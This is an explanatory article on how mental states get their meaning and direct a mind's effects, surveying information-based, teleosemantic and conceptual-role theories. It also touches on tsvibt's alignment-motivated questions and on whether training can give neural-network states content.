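# How mental elements get their meaning and how they direct a mind's effects on the world

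## What is the question about mental elements, meaning and direction?

Some of a mind's states represent things, and some guide what it does. Philosophers usually study these two roles separately. Philosophers of mind and theorists of artificial agents have not settled how the roles fit together, or whether either stays the same when a mind learns something it had no concepts for.

The term *mental element* comes from Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to act as people want) who posts as tsvibt. It covers anything that helps make up a mind, at any level of description. *Structure, creativity, and novelty* (tsvibt, 2022) gives examples including beliefs, memories, drives, emotions, axioms and grammar.

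### A walk to the shop

A person who wants ice cream walks to a shop to get some. One state in the person's head stands for where the shop is, say two streets north. Another state makes the person walk there and not to the library, whose location the person knows just as well.

The physical state that stands for something, presumably some pattern of neural activity, is the *vehicle*. What it stands for, such as that the shop is two streets north, is its *content*, or meaning. A neuroscientist could in principle record the vehicle, which is inside the skull. The content is about a street, and a pencilled map could have the same content. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) start from roughly this picture in *Use and usability*, a review by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists. They add that the thing a state stands for need not exist, as with an imagined unicorn, and that they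 themselves may not all agree on one concept of representation.

Now suppose the shop moved last month. The person still walks north and finds a shuttered window. This is *misrepresentation*, in which the vehicle represents the world as being a way it is not. Any account of content has to allow for it, which is hard to do if a state means whatever it carries information about (whatever it reliably varies with). Baker and colleagues test this view on someone wearing prism glasses that flip the incoming image. The wearer reaches left for an object on the right, apparently because their visual system misrepresents where things are. But their visual states vary with the scene as closely as anyone else's, so the amount of information those states carry cannot be what makes the wearer wrong.

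*Use* is the part a vehicle plays in producing later states of the mind and, eventually, behaviour. A state can carry information without having any use. In another example from the same review, the texture of a maze's walls is irrelevant to a rat looking for food, though it would matter if the rat were looking for a place to climb out. The signals leaving the retina already contain the information needed to identify an object, but they need much more processing before the rest of the brain can use it. A state might also hold relevant information in a convenient format and still do nothing. For example, the memory of where the shop is does nothing of interest on most days.

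On the day of the walk, the person uses it to predict what walking north will lead to. A mind's *world-model* consists of the elements it uses to predict what will happen, including the results of its own actions. The walker's world-model includes the shop's location and opening hours, and also the less noticeable fact that walking gets people to places.

To act, the person needs preferences as well as predictions. Decision theorists represent preferences with a *utility function*, which gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. An idealised agent takes the action with the highest expected utility, the average of the outcomes' numbers weighted by how probable each outcome is. Suppose eating ice cream has a utility of 10, staying at home 3 and a wasted walk 1, and the person thinks it 80% likely that the shop is open. Walking then has an expected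 utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 1 = 8.2, which is higher than 3, so the person goes. If the person instead thinks it only 10% likely that the shop is open, the expected utility of walking falls to 1.9. If the probability stays at 80% but the utility of ice cream drops to 2, it falls to 1.8. In both cases the person stays at home, and a neighbour who saw only this could not tell whether the person's belief or preference had changed.

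Real people almost certainly have no such table of scores. In a later post, *Telopheme, telophore, and telotect* (2023), tsvibt holds that humans have no single element that determines their ultimate effects, "at least not yet". The utility function is still useful as the clearest imaginable example of an element that directs a mind's effects.

The neighbour cannot intervene on the walker's internal states. An *intervention* sets an internal state to a chosen value from outside, and the experimenter then observes what changes. If someone could rewrite the walker's location state so that it represented the shop as two streets south, and the walker turned south, that would be strong evidence that the state was in use and some evidence about its content. An intervention can also change the idealised agent's goal. Given a new utility function, the agent uses everything it knows to pursue a different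 outcome. But tsvibt attaches a big condition to this. Whoever writes the new function must be able to translate their own talk of possible worlds faithfully into the agent's, so the problem of steering the agent includes a problem about meaning.

Neuroscientists can intervene on brains with methods such as optogenetics, which uses light to switch neurons on or off. The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* cautions that many interpretations of such work treat the neural activity itself as the only cause. The brain's standing condition, especially its pattern of synaptic connections, also matters because it explains why a given burst of activity has the effects it does. The rewritten location state would turn the walker south only if their brain had the right wiring and they still wanted ice cream.

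### The effects of a mind

The effects discussed so far have been steps along a pavement. In an essay on what determines the effects of a mind, tsvibt (2023) defines a mind's effects more broadly, as all the differences between the world as it is and the world as it would have been had the mind never existed. The walker's effects include one scoop fewer in the tub, some money in the till, and whatever follows for the next child in the queue, who wanted that flavour.

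The size of these differences depends on how capable the mind is. Their *direction*, what kind of difference the mind makes, is a separate matter. Imagine a second person, just as clever and well informed, who walks the same two streets because they want the shop closed down. The two people share a world-model, at least as far as the shop goes, and take the same ten-minute route, but they have very different effects on the shop. In *Control*, tsvibt (2022) describes this in terms of the idealised agent, where the outcome aimed at sets the direction and the decision-making machinery sets the magnitude. If one replaced the agent's utility function with another, the machinery would be organised in much the same way, but the results would change completely.

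Psychologists make a partly similar division. According to *A critique of motivation constructs to explain higher-order behavior*, they split motivation into an energising part, which they call motives or needs, and a directing part, which they call goals or values. The energising part is supposed to explain why behaviour starts at all, whereas the size of a mind's effects depends on what happens in the world afterwards. A very listless person may still have large effects if they own a factory.

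Many effects are also only steps on the way to something else. The walker opens the shop door to get in, and it swings shut again. tsvibt is interested in *final effects*, the differences a mind makes that are not merely steps towards something else and that it will not later undo. A reader objected in a comment on the essay that if all moments of time are equally real, no effect is ever reversible. That may be right as metaphysics, but one can still ask whether an effect lasts, such as whether the door is still open next week. tsvibt admits that "direction" is only a metaphor. The word suggests that there is something compact to understand about a mind's effects, and there might not be.

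### Three questions and where they come from

The question has three parts. What gives a mental element its meaning? What lets an element steer what the mind does? And does the meaning, or the steering, persist when the mind comes to understand something new?

The question about meaning belongs to the philosophy of mental content. The difficulty is easiest to see in small systems, such as the cells in the primary visual cortex that respond when a brighter patch lies next to a darker one at a certain angle. Baker and colleagues point out that such a cell could represent an edge in the image, the boundary between two objects, or a bit of visual texture. Its response varies with all three. A theory of content has to explain what, if anything, would make one of these the meaning.

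The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein put forward the influential idea that the meaning of a word lies in its use. The linguist Esa Itkonen reads "use" as a web of shared norms, comparable to the rules of a game. "Shop" means what it does in something like the way that a bishop in chess moves diagonally, because people hold one another to the rule. Itkonen uses this reading to argue against linguists who identify a word's meaning with a private mental representation. On this reading, the idea is hard to apply to the walker's neural state, which is not part of any shared practice and which nobody corrects for breaking a rule. Philosophers who do apply it to mental states generally take "use" to mean the causal role a vehicle plays inside a mind. They then need something to replace the norms, since without norms it is unclear what could make a use mistaken.

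The question about steering belongs to the theory of action, which studies the difference between doing something and having something happen to one. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, observes that philosophers have mostly taken deliberate human action as their model, which makes it difficult to give a positive account of more elementary agents. The walker fits this model well, with a belief about the shop and a desire for ice cream that seem to do different jobs. A rat in a maze fits less well. Even in humans, it is not obvious which part does the steering. One straightforward answer is the brain's explicit representations of value, either of how good an outcome is in itself or of how much value an action can be expected to bring. Aronowitz (2024), in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, argues that identifying a person's values with either kind of representation is incomplete.

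Such doubts are why tsvibt prefers the word "control" to "values". "Values" suggests that a mind has some fixed ultimate ends, that they are separate from its other elements, and that if the mind pushes the world in some direction, that direction must be written down somewhere inside it. "Control" assumes less, but saying that a desire for ice cream controls where someone is walking still explains their route. They are selecting actions by whether they lead to ice cream, and this path does. One commenter found this use of the word far too loose. The commenter would say a system has control only if it senses some variable and acts to keep it near a reference value, as a thermostat does. By that definition, an avalanche that flattens a village controls nothing. The walk counts as controlled under either definition, since a person who meets a closed road will go around it.

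The question about new understanding is the least familiar of the three. *The voyage of novelty* (tsvibt, 2023) defines *novelty* as understanding that does not readily translate into anything the mind already had. Learning that the shop now shuts at six is an ordinary update, because it fits with what the walker already thinks. Control sometimes survives novelty. In an example from *Control*, a householder heats the house with materials that an alchemical handbook lists as high in phlogiston, the substance that chemists once thought burning released. After learning about oxidation, the householder abandons the idea of phlogiston altogether but keeps burning the same materials.

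But suppose the walker learns enough food chemistry to see that the shop's tubs contain whipped vegetable fat and no cream. It is then unclear whether they had wanted ice cream or just something cold and sweet in a cone, because nothing in their earlier behaviour distinguished the two. In *A hermeneutic net for agency*, tsvibt (2023) writes that when it is ambiguous what an agent's values refer to, the agent has to choose how to resolve the ambiguity, and in doing so it chooses its values.

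### How the questions came together

At this point the three questions are hard to separate, and tsvibt's posts of 2022 and 2023 try to work on them together. In the first, from June 2022, tsvibt starts from an admitted confusion about how values relate to understanding. The link to meaning is clearest in *The fraught voyage of aligned novelty* (2023), which argues that what an element amounts to depends on the elements around it. If a mind starts rejecting sets of sentences that contradict each other, every sentence it accepts takes on a different kind of meaning, even though the sentences themselves haven't changed. An observer who had correctly worked out what an element did in the mind may therefore be wrong about it after a change elsewhere in the mind. There may also be no clear line between a mind's values and its understanding, in which case its values change along with everything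 else. *A hermeneutic net for agency* accordingly includes reference and meaning in a long list with goals, desire and control, as concepts to clarify together because each keeps turning up in attempts to define the others.

On tsvibt's view, people want powerful artificial minds because such minds would understand things that people do not, and the makers would like to specify in advance what effects those minds will have. tsvibt argues that they first have to know what determines the effects of minds in general. A maker cannot just run a mind and adjust it until everything it does is right, because nobody can check everything it does. Even a program that sorts lists has too many possible inputs to check them all. Nor can the maker settle every detail of the mind by hand, since a mind built that way would discover nothing and would be of little use. The maker therefore needs to find something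 inside a growing mind that determines the direction of its effects, and that the maker can recognise and set.

A critic in the discussion under *We are confused about agency* rejected the order of work, arguing that it is often easier to design one thing that behaves predictably than to establish how an arbitrary thing of the same kind will behave. Programmers, for example, can write programs that they can verify, though they cannot verify every program. Likewise, someone making a mind might need to understand only that mind. tsvibt agreed that it may be unnecessary to understand all minds, or even most of them. The critic also doubted that there is a clean general answer to what determines a mind's effects, any more than there is to what determines how an embryo develops or where an ecosystem ends up. tsvibt replied that these are bad comparisons because a mind can direct itself, at least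 to a large degree, whereas an embryo knocked off course will not correct itself. Still, the 2023 essay had already allowed for the critic's possibility that in some minds no small group of elements determines the effects.

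## Can a history of successful use give an internal state its meaning?

The simplest theory of content is that a state means whatever it carries information about. Information here means correlation. In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, the philosopher Nicholas Shea (2018) says that one thing's being in state F carries information about another's being in state G when the probability of G given F differs from the probability of G on its own. Smoke at a window raises the probability that the house is on fire, so it carries information about fire. On this theory, if a pattern of firing in someone's brain raises the probability that there is a vertical edge ahead, the pattern means that there is a vertical edge ahead.

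The theory is appealing because correlations exist whether or not anyone interprets them. A word like "cat" may get its meaning from the thoughts of the people who use it, but thoughts cannot all get their meanings from further thoughts. Philosophers have therefore looked for something non-mental that could give thoughts their meaning.

An internal state has far too many correlations, and picking the strongest does not help. Shea points out that someone's belief that there is milk in the fridge is better evidence that they have been thinking about food than that there is any milk. A weak correlation can also matter more than a strong one. An animal may do well to flee at a faint sign of a predator, even if such signs usually turn out to be nothing. And a state that makes it likely that an eagle is overhead makes it at least as likely that an eagle or a crow is.

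The example of the person wearing prism glasses showed that the theory cannot account for misrepresentation, and the edge-responding cell in the visual cortex showed that it does not settle what a state represents. Baker and colleagues add that it has trouble explaining how we represent absent things. People imagine and hallucinate, and it is unclear which part of their surroundings a hallucinated cat would correlate with. The theory also counts a great many things as representations. Causes and effects carry information about each other, so a racing heart would represent excitement, and a green leaf would represent last month's sunshine.

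Baker and colleagues respond by separating four aspects of representation. A state may carry *information*. That information may be *useful*, meaning relevant to the system's goals. It may be in a *usable format*, which researchers often test by checking whether a simple decoder that only adds up weighted activity can extract it. Finally, the system may *actually use* the state.

They then sort researchers' ways of talking about representation into three levels. At Level 1, any state that carries information is a representation. At Level 2, the information must be useful or in a usable format. At Level 3, the state must do something. Suppose a volunteer watches a field of moving dots and judges its overall direction of drift. The volunteer's nervous system has states that carry information about many individual dots. All these states count as representations at Level 2 because their information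 is potentially useful, but only those that contribute to the judgement count at Level 3.

The higher levels do allow for error. People sometimes see a face in an electrical socket. If a brain area responded identically to sockets and faces, then judged by information alone, its activity would correctly represent "a face or something like one". But if the area's task is to identify other people, its response to the socket is a mistake. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that Level 2 gives researchers no way to settle a disagreement about what the task is. At Level 3, they look for the state that caused a particular failure, such as whatever made a hand close on empty air as if a cup were there. This still relies on a view of what the movement was for.

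They do not rank the levels. When they informally polled a small number of visitors to their poster at a 2024 neuroscience conference, the answers were spread across the levels, though nobody reported publishing at a higher level than the one they thought at. Level 3 also has gaps. For example, someone who has memorised a foreign phrase by its sound has a stored pattern that does almost nothing until they learn the language. The scheme is useful for noticing when two researchers mean different things by "representation", but it can be used to identify errors only after somebody has specified the system's task. A theory of content would have to derive that task from the system itself.

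### Foxes taken for cats

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the best-known statement of the difficulty in 1987. Suppose a mental state represents cats if and only if cats always cause it. One evening a small fox runs past, and Joan takes it for a cat. Since a fox has now caused the state, the theory implies that the state meant "cat or small fox" all along, so Joan was right. Any other mistake would become a correct use in the same way, by adding another item to the list of causes. This is called the *disjunction problem* because a disjunction is a statement that joins alternatives with "or".

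Even when no one has made a mistake, a thought can be caused by something it isn't about. In an example from an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject, a man hears a friend talk about a childhood dog and is reminded of his own childhood cat. A cat also causes a thought through a chain of many links, including the light it reflects and the image on the retina, and the theory doesn't explain why the thought is about the cat rather than another link.

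Fodor's solution was *asymmetric dependence*, which doesn't rely on history. If cats stopped causing Joan's state, foxes would stop too, because a fox causes it only by looking like a cat. But cats would still cause it if foxes stopped, perhaps because Joan learned to tell the animals apart. The fox connection therefore depends on the cat connection and not the other way round, and the state means whatever causes it through the independent connection. Likewise, talk of dogs can bring the reminiscing man's cat to mind only because he has a state that cats cause.

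The main objection is that these connections hold only for perceivers in working order. Suppose an injury leaves Joan unable to respond to cats, while foxes still set off the same state. Her fox connection then remains without her cat connection, which is the wrong result, so Fodor would have to exclude her. His theory does refer to an "intact" perceiver. But someone is presumably intact when their perceptual systems work properly, so Fodor needed to explain what working properly is. If a system works properly when it does what natural selection favoured it for doing, then asymmetric dependence becomes a version of the kind of theory that Fodor meant to replace, though he could have explained proper working in another way.

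### What a state is for

Hearts pump blood, and they also thump. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood, and the thumping did not contribute. On the most widely held account of biological function, this is why pumping is the heart's function and thumping is a side effect. A diseased heart that can no longer pump still has that function, which is why a doctor can say something is wrong with it.

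*Teleosemantics* is the view that content depends on functions in this sense. Just as a heart can fail to perform its function, a state can fail to match what it has the function of matching, and that failure is misrepresentation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004, last substantially revised in 2022), defenders of the view regard these standards as descriptive, not as obligations.

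Fred Dretske proposed an early version of this view in 1986, in which a state represents what it has the function of indicating. He saw that certain ocean bacteria pose a problem for it. They contain tiny magnets that draw them down along the Earth's magnetic field to sediment with little oxygen, where they can live. A bar magnet held above them can lead them upwards to their deaths. This looks like misrepresentation, and it is if the internal magnets have the function of indicating low oxygen. But if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field, they worked perfectly and the bacteria were unlucky. The history of selection seems to support both descriptions, since the magnets helped the bacteria find low oxygen by following the field.

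Ruth Millikan responds by looking at whatever uses the state. In her theory, a *producer* makes the representation and a *consumer* responds to it. When a beaver sees danger it slaps its tail on the water, and other beavers dive. To find out what the slap means, Millikan first asks what diving is for, and then what the slap had to correspond to on the past occasions when diving helped beavers to survive. The answer is danger nearby, so that is what the slap means. Most of the slaps could have been false alarms, provided that diving helped often enough. In the bacteria, the parts that respond to the magnet succeed only if it points towards less oxygen, so Millikan takes the magnet's direction to represent where there is less oxygen.

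When a honeybee returns to the hive and dances, the direction and duration of its waggling vary with the direction and distance of nectar. In Shea's illustration, two seconds of vertical waggling might mean nectar 400 metres away in the direction of the sun. Millikan uses a single rule to assign content to the whole range of dances, so even a combination of direction and distance that no bee has danced before has a meaning. This extends content a little beyond past use, although according to an old argument, past use never settles which rule a user is following.

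David Papineau's theory begins with desires. The content of a desire is the effect that led evolution or learning to favour the ability to form it, and the content of a belief is the condition that guarantees that actions based on it will satisfy the desires behind them. If someone who wants ice cream walks two streets north, their belief is true if walking north will get them ice cream. But walking north will work only if the shop is there, is open and has not run out. Because people always act on several beliefs together, Papineau applies the formula to whole sets of beliefs and works out what each belief contributes by comparing sets that share it. Critics reply that even true beliefs don't guarantee success, which also depends on gravity, oxygen and other things that the walker may have no beliefs about.

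New desires are also a problem. If John wants to bury his broken phone under a magnolia tree, past selection is very unlikely to have favoured that desire. Papineau could reply that the desire gets its content from its component concepts, which got their content from their use in more ordinary desires and beliefs. He would then need an account of how concepts combine, and perhaps of how relations among a mind's elements help determine content. For simpler creatures, Papineau later adopted a view much closer to Millikan's. In his *Teleosemantics* (2016), the way monkeys respond to a call determines its content, which is the circumstance in which that behaviour would help them survive.

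Karen Neander's theory focuses on the system that produces an internal state. Sensory systems have what she calls response functions, meaning that evolution favoured them because they went into a certain state in response to a certain cause. The state represents that cause. If the visual system evolved to go into a particular state in response to red things, the state means that something red is present. The visual system also responds to the light that red things reflect, so Neander adds a condition to determine which cause the state represents. The system's response to the light was a means of responding to the things, and not vice versa, so the state represents the things rather than the light.

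### Fly, food or dark speck?

Philosophers have tested all these theories on the frog. When something small and dark moves across a frog's field of view, a state in its visual system leads it to shoot out its tongue. Baker and colleagues describe studies that reported that frogs hunted cardboard cut-outs just as they hunted worms, provided the cut-outs had roughly the right shape and movement. If the frogs used their ordinary mechanisms to detect the cut-outs, then prey detection does not depend on features that worms and cardboard do not share.

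Fodor used the frog to argue against teleosemantics. Suppose that in the frog's pond all the flies are small, dark, moving things, and all the small, dark, moving things are flies. Then snapping at flies is as good for the frog as snapping at small, dark, moving things, and selection cannot have favored one over the other. The standard reply is that selection can favor one of two properties that occur together. Hearts both pump and thump, for example, but only pumping explains why there are hearts. In the frog's case, however, more than one property of the prey explains the frog's success. Frogs detected their prey because it was small, dark and moving, and they lived to breed because it was nutritious.

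On Millikan's theory, the state's consumer is the frog's prey-catching machinery. Its job is to feed the frog, and it did that job only when there was food where the tongue landed, so the state means that there is frog food there. Papineau held in 1998 that the content of such a state is indeterminate, because he doubted that creatures without beliefs and desires have determinate contents. His 2016 account presumably agrees with Millikan's, since it bases content on what would make the snap fulfil its function. Neander holds that the state means that something small, dark and moving is there, because a frog's visual system cannot detect nutritional value and evolution cannot have favoured a sensitivity that no frog had.

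Some philosophers think the frog's state means "fly". Manolo Martínez argues that it represents the natural kind that explains why the small dark things are so often nutritious. Nicholas Agar combines the proposed meanings, so that the state means small, dark, moving frog food.

The choice determines what counts as a mistake. If a healthy frog snaps at a dark pellet flicked past it, the frog has misrepresented the pellet on Millikan's theory but represented it correctly on Neander's. Neander's theory can still count other responses as errors, such as when frogs with damage to the thalamus, a relay area in the brain, try to catch an experimenter's hand or even their own limbs.

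Millikan's theory may have the opposite problem of making the content too specific. A diseased fly would not have helped the frog, nor would a healthy fly with a crow nearby. Neander therefore argued that on Millikan's theory the state would have to mean something like "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan answers that a state can have such a specific content only if its producer has the job of detecting the conditions it specifies, and nothing reaching the frog's eye carries information about infections or crows. This may be a good answer, but it gives the producer a larger role than Millikan's early statements of the theory suggested.

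Paul Pietroski sharpens the disagreement with a story about imaginary animals called kimu. They are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a state that red things cause and that they enjoy. Every morning, the kimu with the mutation climb the nearest hill to see the red sunrise, and so happen to avoid the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. The mutation spreads only because it helps them avoid the snorf. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are no snorf in that direction. Pietroski objects that a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and would happily run into a crowd of them to reach a red flag. Millikan accepts that the state has this meaning, and asks how else a tortoise, which cannot see nutritiousness, could represent something as food. On Neander's theory, the state means "red", but the theory has trouble with states whose contents could not have caused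 them, such as a thought about tomorrow. She offers it only as a theory of sensory states.

Artiga proposes a new solution in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things* and judges that none of the many earlier ones has convinced philosophers generally. Some think that no solution is necessary. Karl Bergman, for instance, holds that the frog's state is just vague between the candidates, which would explain why people who agree about the biology still cannot agree about the content. This view has some merit, because the candidates are useful for different purposes. "Small, dark and moving" is better for predicting what a frog will snap at next, while "food" is better for predicting which snaps will benefit the frog and what would happen to frogs over many generations if the pond filled with pellets. A theory that has to choose a single content will lose one of these uses.

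### Shea's account, with a worked example

Shea keeps the idea that content depends on history but broadens the kinds of history that count. He also drops the requirement for a separate consumer, because brain circuits have so many loops and cross-connections that it is often hard to tell the producer from the consumer, as one can tell senders from receivers in a beaver colony. He limits his account to states such as those that guide a reaching arm, and leaves out beliefs, desires and conscious experience.

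The first ingredient is a relation that the system can exploit, which may be a correlation or a match in structure like that between a map and a town. A useful correlation has to hold across new cases for the same underlying reason. Suppose a particular shade of green is a sign of dangerous bacteria on meat and of a plant toxin on certain leaves. Someone who falls ill from green meat and then avoids the leaves is right, but only by luck, because what makes green a bad sign on meat has nothing to do with leaves.

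The next part of Shea's account is a *task function*, an outcome the system has the job of producing. An outcome qualifies only if it is *robust*, meaning the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and in a range of external conditions. A ball that constantly shakes itself will reach the bottom of a shallow crater from almost anywhere, but Shea does not count this outcome as robust because the shaking is not a response to anything.

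The outcome must also be *stabilised*, which means that producing it in the past helps to explain why the system produces it now. This requires that natural selection favoured ancestors that produced it, that the individual learned to produce it from feedback, or that it helped to keep an individual organism alive. Shea accepts deliberate design in place of stabilisation, but the resulting contents come from the designer's mind and so cannot explain how meaning originates. He requires actual history because almost any outcome would help a creature in some circumstances, and because a benefit that has not happened yet cannot explain present behaviour.

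Shea illustrates all this with a very simple machine, which is easier to follow with some numbers. A wheeled device sits on a straight track marked in metres. An internal register, *r*, keeps track of how far the device is from the left end. Another register, *t*, holds a target number. The device calculates the difference

δ = *t* − *r*

and turns its wheels accordingly, to the right if δ is positive, to the left if it is negative, and not at all if it is zero. With *t* set to 10, a device at the 3-metre mark has δ = 7, so it rolls right and stops at 10. If someone moves it to 14, δ becomes −4 and it rolls back.

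Stopping at 10 is robust, but so far there is no reason to call it a success. Now put a charger at the 10-metre mark, and let *t* change at random every so often until the device happens to reach the charger, after which *t* stays fixed. The device goes to 4, then to 17, then to 10, where it charges. From then on it returns to 10 whenever anyone moves it. Reaching the charger is now a task function, because charging there explains why the device has the setting that takes it there. (Shea also tells a version in which recharging counts because it keeps the device going. His own definition reserves that kind of stabilisation for organisms, so the learning version is a safer example.)

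The contents follow from how the device does its task. The device returns to the charger because *r* correlates with its distance from the end of the track and δ with the distance it still has to go, so *r* and δ represent those distances. The voltage in the position sensor also correlates with *r*, but it helps to explain the device's arrival only because it varies with position. Position explains the arrival directly, so Shea counts it as the content of *r*.

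Now suppose a fault makes *r* read 2 too high. The device stops at the 8-metre mark, where *r* is 10 and δ is 0, and its battery runs down. It missed the charger because *r* represented it as being at the 10-metre mark. *r* still varies perfectly with position, so it carries as much information as it did before the fault. The same was true of the prism glasses, but here the device's history of successful use makes the reading wrong. If *t* then started changing again and settled at 12, the device would find the charger once more, and a reading of 12 would presumably come to mean the 10-metre mark. People who wear prism goggles for a while adapt their reaching in a roughly similar way.

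In a reply to critics, Shea argues that combining these ingredients is not arbitrary because they tend to occur together in nature. He says that the processes that stabilise outcomes also favour robust ones, and that computing with states that correspond to the world is a good way to achieve robustness. Some critics still think his conditions are too easy to meet. For example, a plant that closes its flowers in response to either cold or darkness produces a minimally robust outcome. Shea's way of determining content also resembles Millikan's, so it may share the problem of overly specific contents.

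Another problem is which history matters. A rat that learns to press a lever to stimulate its brain's reward centres thereby acquires a new task function, even though the pressing doesn't help it survive and would be disastrous for its descendants. Shea accepts that different kinds of stabilisation can conflict, and thinks that representation explains less when they do. He doesn't give one kind of history priority. If content depends on what a system is for, a creature with conflicting tasks may have states that are correct relative to one task and mistaken relative to another.

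### Swampman and trained networks

In 1987 the philosopher Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of himself. Swampman would walk to Davidson's house, greet his friends and talk about philosophy, and nobody would notice the difference. But Swampman has no ancestors and has never learned anything, so according to the theories of Millikan and Neander, none of its internal states has any content. They imply that Swampman doesn't see or want anything, or have any opinions about philosophy, which many people find very hard to believe.

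Neander replies that the intuition that Swampman has thoughts comes from a normally reliable habit. In nature, anything as intricate as an eye has a history of selection, so people assume such a history even in a story that rules it out. She and Millikan also compare content to water. In 1700 someone could have imagined water that was not H₂O, but there could be no such thing. In the same way, they argue, people can imagine that Swampman has thoughts even if that is impossible. Papineau takes teleosemantics to be a claim about what content is in the actual world, so he thinks a merely possible exception doesn't refute it. Peter Schulte objects that a theory that allows the exception has not explained what content consists in.

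Consciousness is a further problem for historical theories of content. If experience depends only on what is physically inside a person at the moment, then Swampman has experiences. When a tomato is in front of him, it will seem to him that there is something red, and that sounds like a state with content. Defenders of these theories must either deny that Swampman has experiences or hold that experience is possible without content. Another option is to define functions without history, as Bence Nanay does in terms of what would contribute to an organism's fitness, but this faces Shea's objection that nearly anything would contribute in some circumstances.

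Shea accepts that Swampman has no contents at first, but argues that they are not needed at that point, because scientists use contents to explain why behaviour succeeds or fails. Suppose two monkeys have just appeared by accident in a swamp, and one reaches for grapes while the other reaches 15 degrees to the right of every grape. Shea denies that the second is doing it wrong, since nothing has yet made getting grapes the monkeys' task. Once the first monkey has eaten some grapes, and eating them has kept it alive and reinforced the way it reaches, getting grapes is its task and it has states that represent where grapes are. Contents accumulate in this way one task at a time, without generations of selection.

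This consequence is much easier to accept than the original one. The reply may be convincing for a swamp monkey's reaching, but Shea's theory does not cover beliefs, which are the part of the story people care about most. It therefore doesn't settle whether Davidson's Swampman has views on philosophy, on the first day or later.

Artificial neural networks are a real case of this question, since they have no evolutionary history either. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, observe that a theory based only on evolution will be hard to apply to large language models, and suggest that Shea's reply offers a way round this. Training might supply the history if it stabilises internal states that make the network succeed.

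Landau and Keren's main target is the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Huh and colleagues tested whether different models treat the same inputs as similar. They found that the match improves as models get larger and better, even between models of different kinds, and suggested that all of them are approaching a single underlying reality. Landau and Keren object that this evidence is still correlational. It can show that two models organise their inputs alike, but not what either model's states are about, so it does not help with the disjunction problem. They also cite a 2026 study by Gröger and colleagues, which showed that larger models have more opportunities to match by chance. After correcting for this, the study found that many of the reported effects disappeared, although some more modest, local similarities remained.

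Landau and Keren do not settle whether training is the right kind of history. They recommend finding out which components of a network contribute to a given task, and doubt that it makes sense to assign content without reference to any task. (They also attribute to Shea an emphasis on downstream consumers. He does care about downstream effects, but avoiding dedicated consumers is one of the points of his theory.)

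The meaning a history of use could give a state depends largely on the task. If a network learns by predicting the next word, training keeps whatever internal states improve its predictions of text. Suppose one of those states is active whenever the text concerns Paris. It might represent the city or a pattern in how people write. This closely resembles the dispute over whether the frog's state represents a dark speck or food, where the text corresponds to the speck and the city to the food.

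Someone who hears a loon several times may learn the pattern of its song simply because brains pick up patterns. Shea thinks that this alone leaves open whether the new state is for tracking one bird, loons in general or a sequence of sounds. Feedback on what the learner then does with the state can determine which. Next-word training provides feedback only about text, so it is doubtful, on Shea's theory, that this training could give a state the function of tracking the city itself. Training in which success depends on something beyond the text, such as whether a robot reaches its charger, could more plausibly give a state the function of tracking that thing.

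## Can an element's role among other elements give it its meaning?

Theories that base meaning on a history of use suit states that track something, such as a fly or the distance to a charger, but the concept "and" is harder for them to explain. No object or property causes it the way flies cause a state in a frog, yet English speakers know what "and" means and reason with it.

People who understand the word "and" seem to know a few rules for using it. From "the shop is open" and "it is raining", they may infer "the shop is open and it is raining". From the longer sentence, they may infer either part. Logicians call a rule that brings a word into an argument an *introduction rule*, and one that takes it out an *elimination rule*. If people used the word "blick" according to exactly these rules, travellers who met them would translate it as "and" without asking what it refers to.

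*Conceptual role semantics* extends this idea to thought in general. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conceptual Role Semantics*, supporters of the view hold that an item's meaning depends on what people do with it, not on what it is made of or what accompanies it. Gilbert Harman (1987), in *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics*, holds that sentences get their meanings from thoughts, thoughts get their contents from concepts, and concepts get theirs from their roles in perception, inference and decisions about what to do. He is concerned with the use of symbols in calculation, such as adding up a column of figures, rather than in communication. He assigns roles to concepts rather than to whole beliefs because most possible beliefs have no regular role in anyone's thinking. The belief that one has bathed in Coca-Cola, for example, has no such role but would still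 have a definite content.

Harman's rules for "not" are a little more complicated than those for "and". The thought not-P is obviously inconsistent with P, and anything else obviously inconsistent with P obviously implies not-P. Colour concepts depend more on perception, but they also depend on inference. For example, we infer from the green colour of some fruits that they are unripe, and from a spot being red that it is not green.

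Many of a state's causes and effects have nothing to do with its meaning. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, compares conceptual role to the culinary role of herring, which includes only some of the things herring do. Similarly, a symbol's conceptual role includes only the causes and effects that contribute to inference, decision and the like. Suppose a mind contains a symbol that joins FELIX IS A CAT to FELIX IS AN ANIMAL. The symbol means "if … then" provided that it has effects such as these: when the mind accepts that Felix is a cat, it tends to accept that he is an animal; when it accepts that he is not an animal, it tends to accept that he is not a cat; and when it wonders whether he is an animal, it tends to check whether he is a cat.

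The view is also attractive for words that people can't learn one at a time. Physics students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together, by solving problems with them, because these terms can't be defined in more familiar words. Block (1997) holds in *Semantics, Conceptual Role* that this also explains why modern scientists have to learn some of the old vocabulary before they can understand the phlogiston theory. No modern term, or combination of terms, has the role that "principle" had for the chemists who used that theory.

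### A word with bad rules

In 1960 the logician Arthur Prior invented the word "tonk" to show that a set of rules can let one prove anything from anything. The introduction rule allows anyone who accepts A to infer "A tonk B", whatever B may be. The elimination rule allows anyone who accepts "A tonk B" to infer B. As Dicher and Paoli (2026) observe, "tonk" is introduced like "or" and eliminated like "and". So from "the shop is open" one may infer "the shop is open tonk the moon is made of cheese", and then that the moon is made of cheese.

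Most philosophers conclude that rules give a word a meaning only if they meet some further condition. The logician Nuel Belnap proposed that a new word must not let people derive any new sentences that don't contain it. "And" passes this test, but "tonk" fails because it lets people derive the sentence about the moon, which doesn't contain "tonk". The test depends on what people could already derive, so whether rules give even a logical word a meaning depends partly on the rest of the language.

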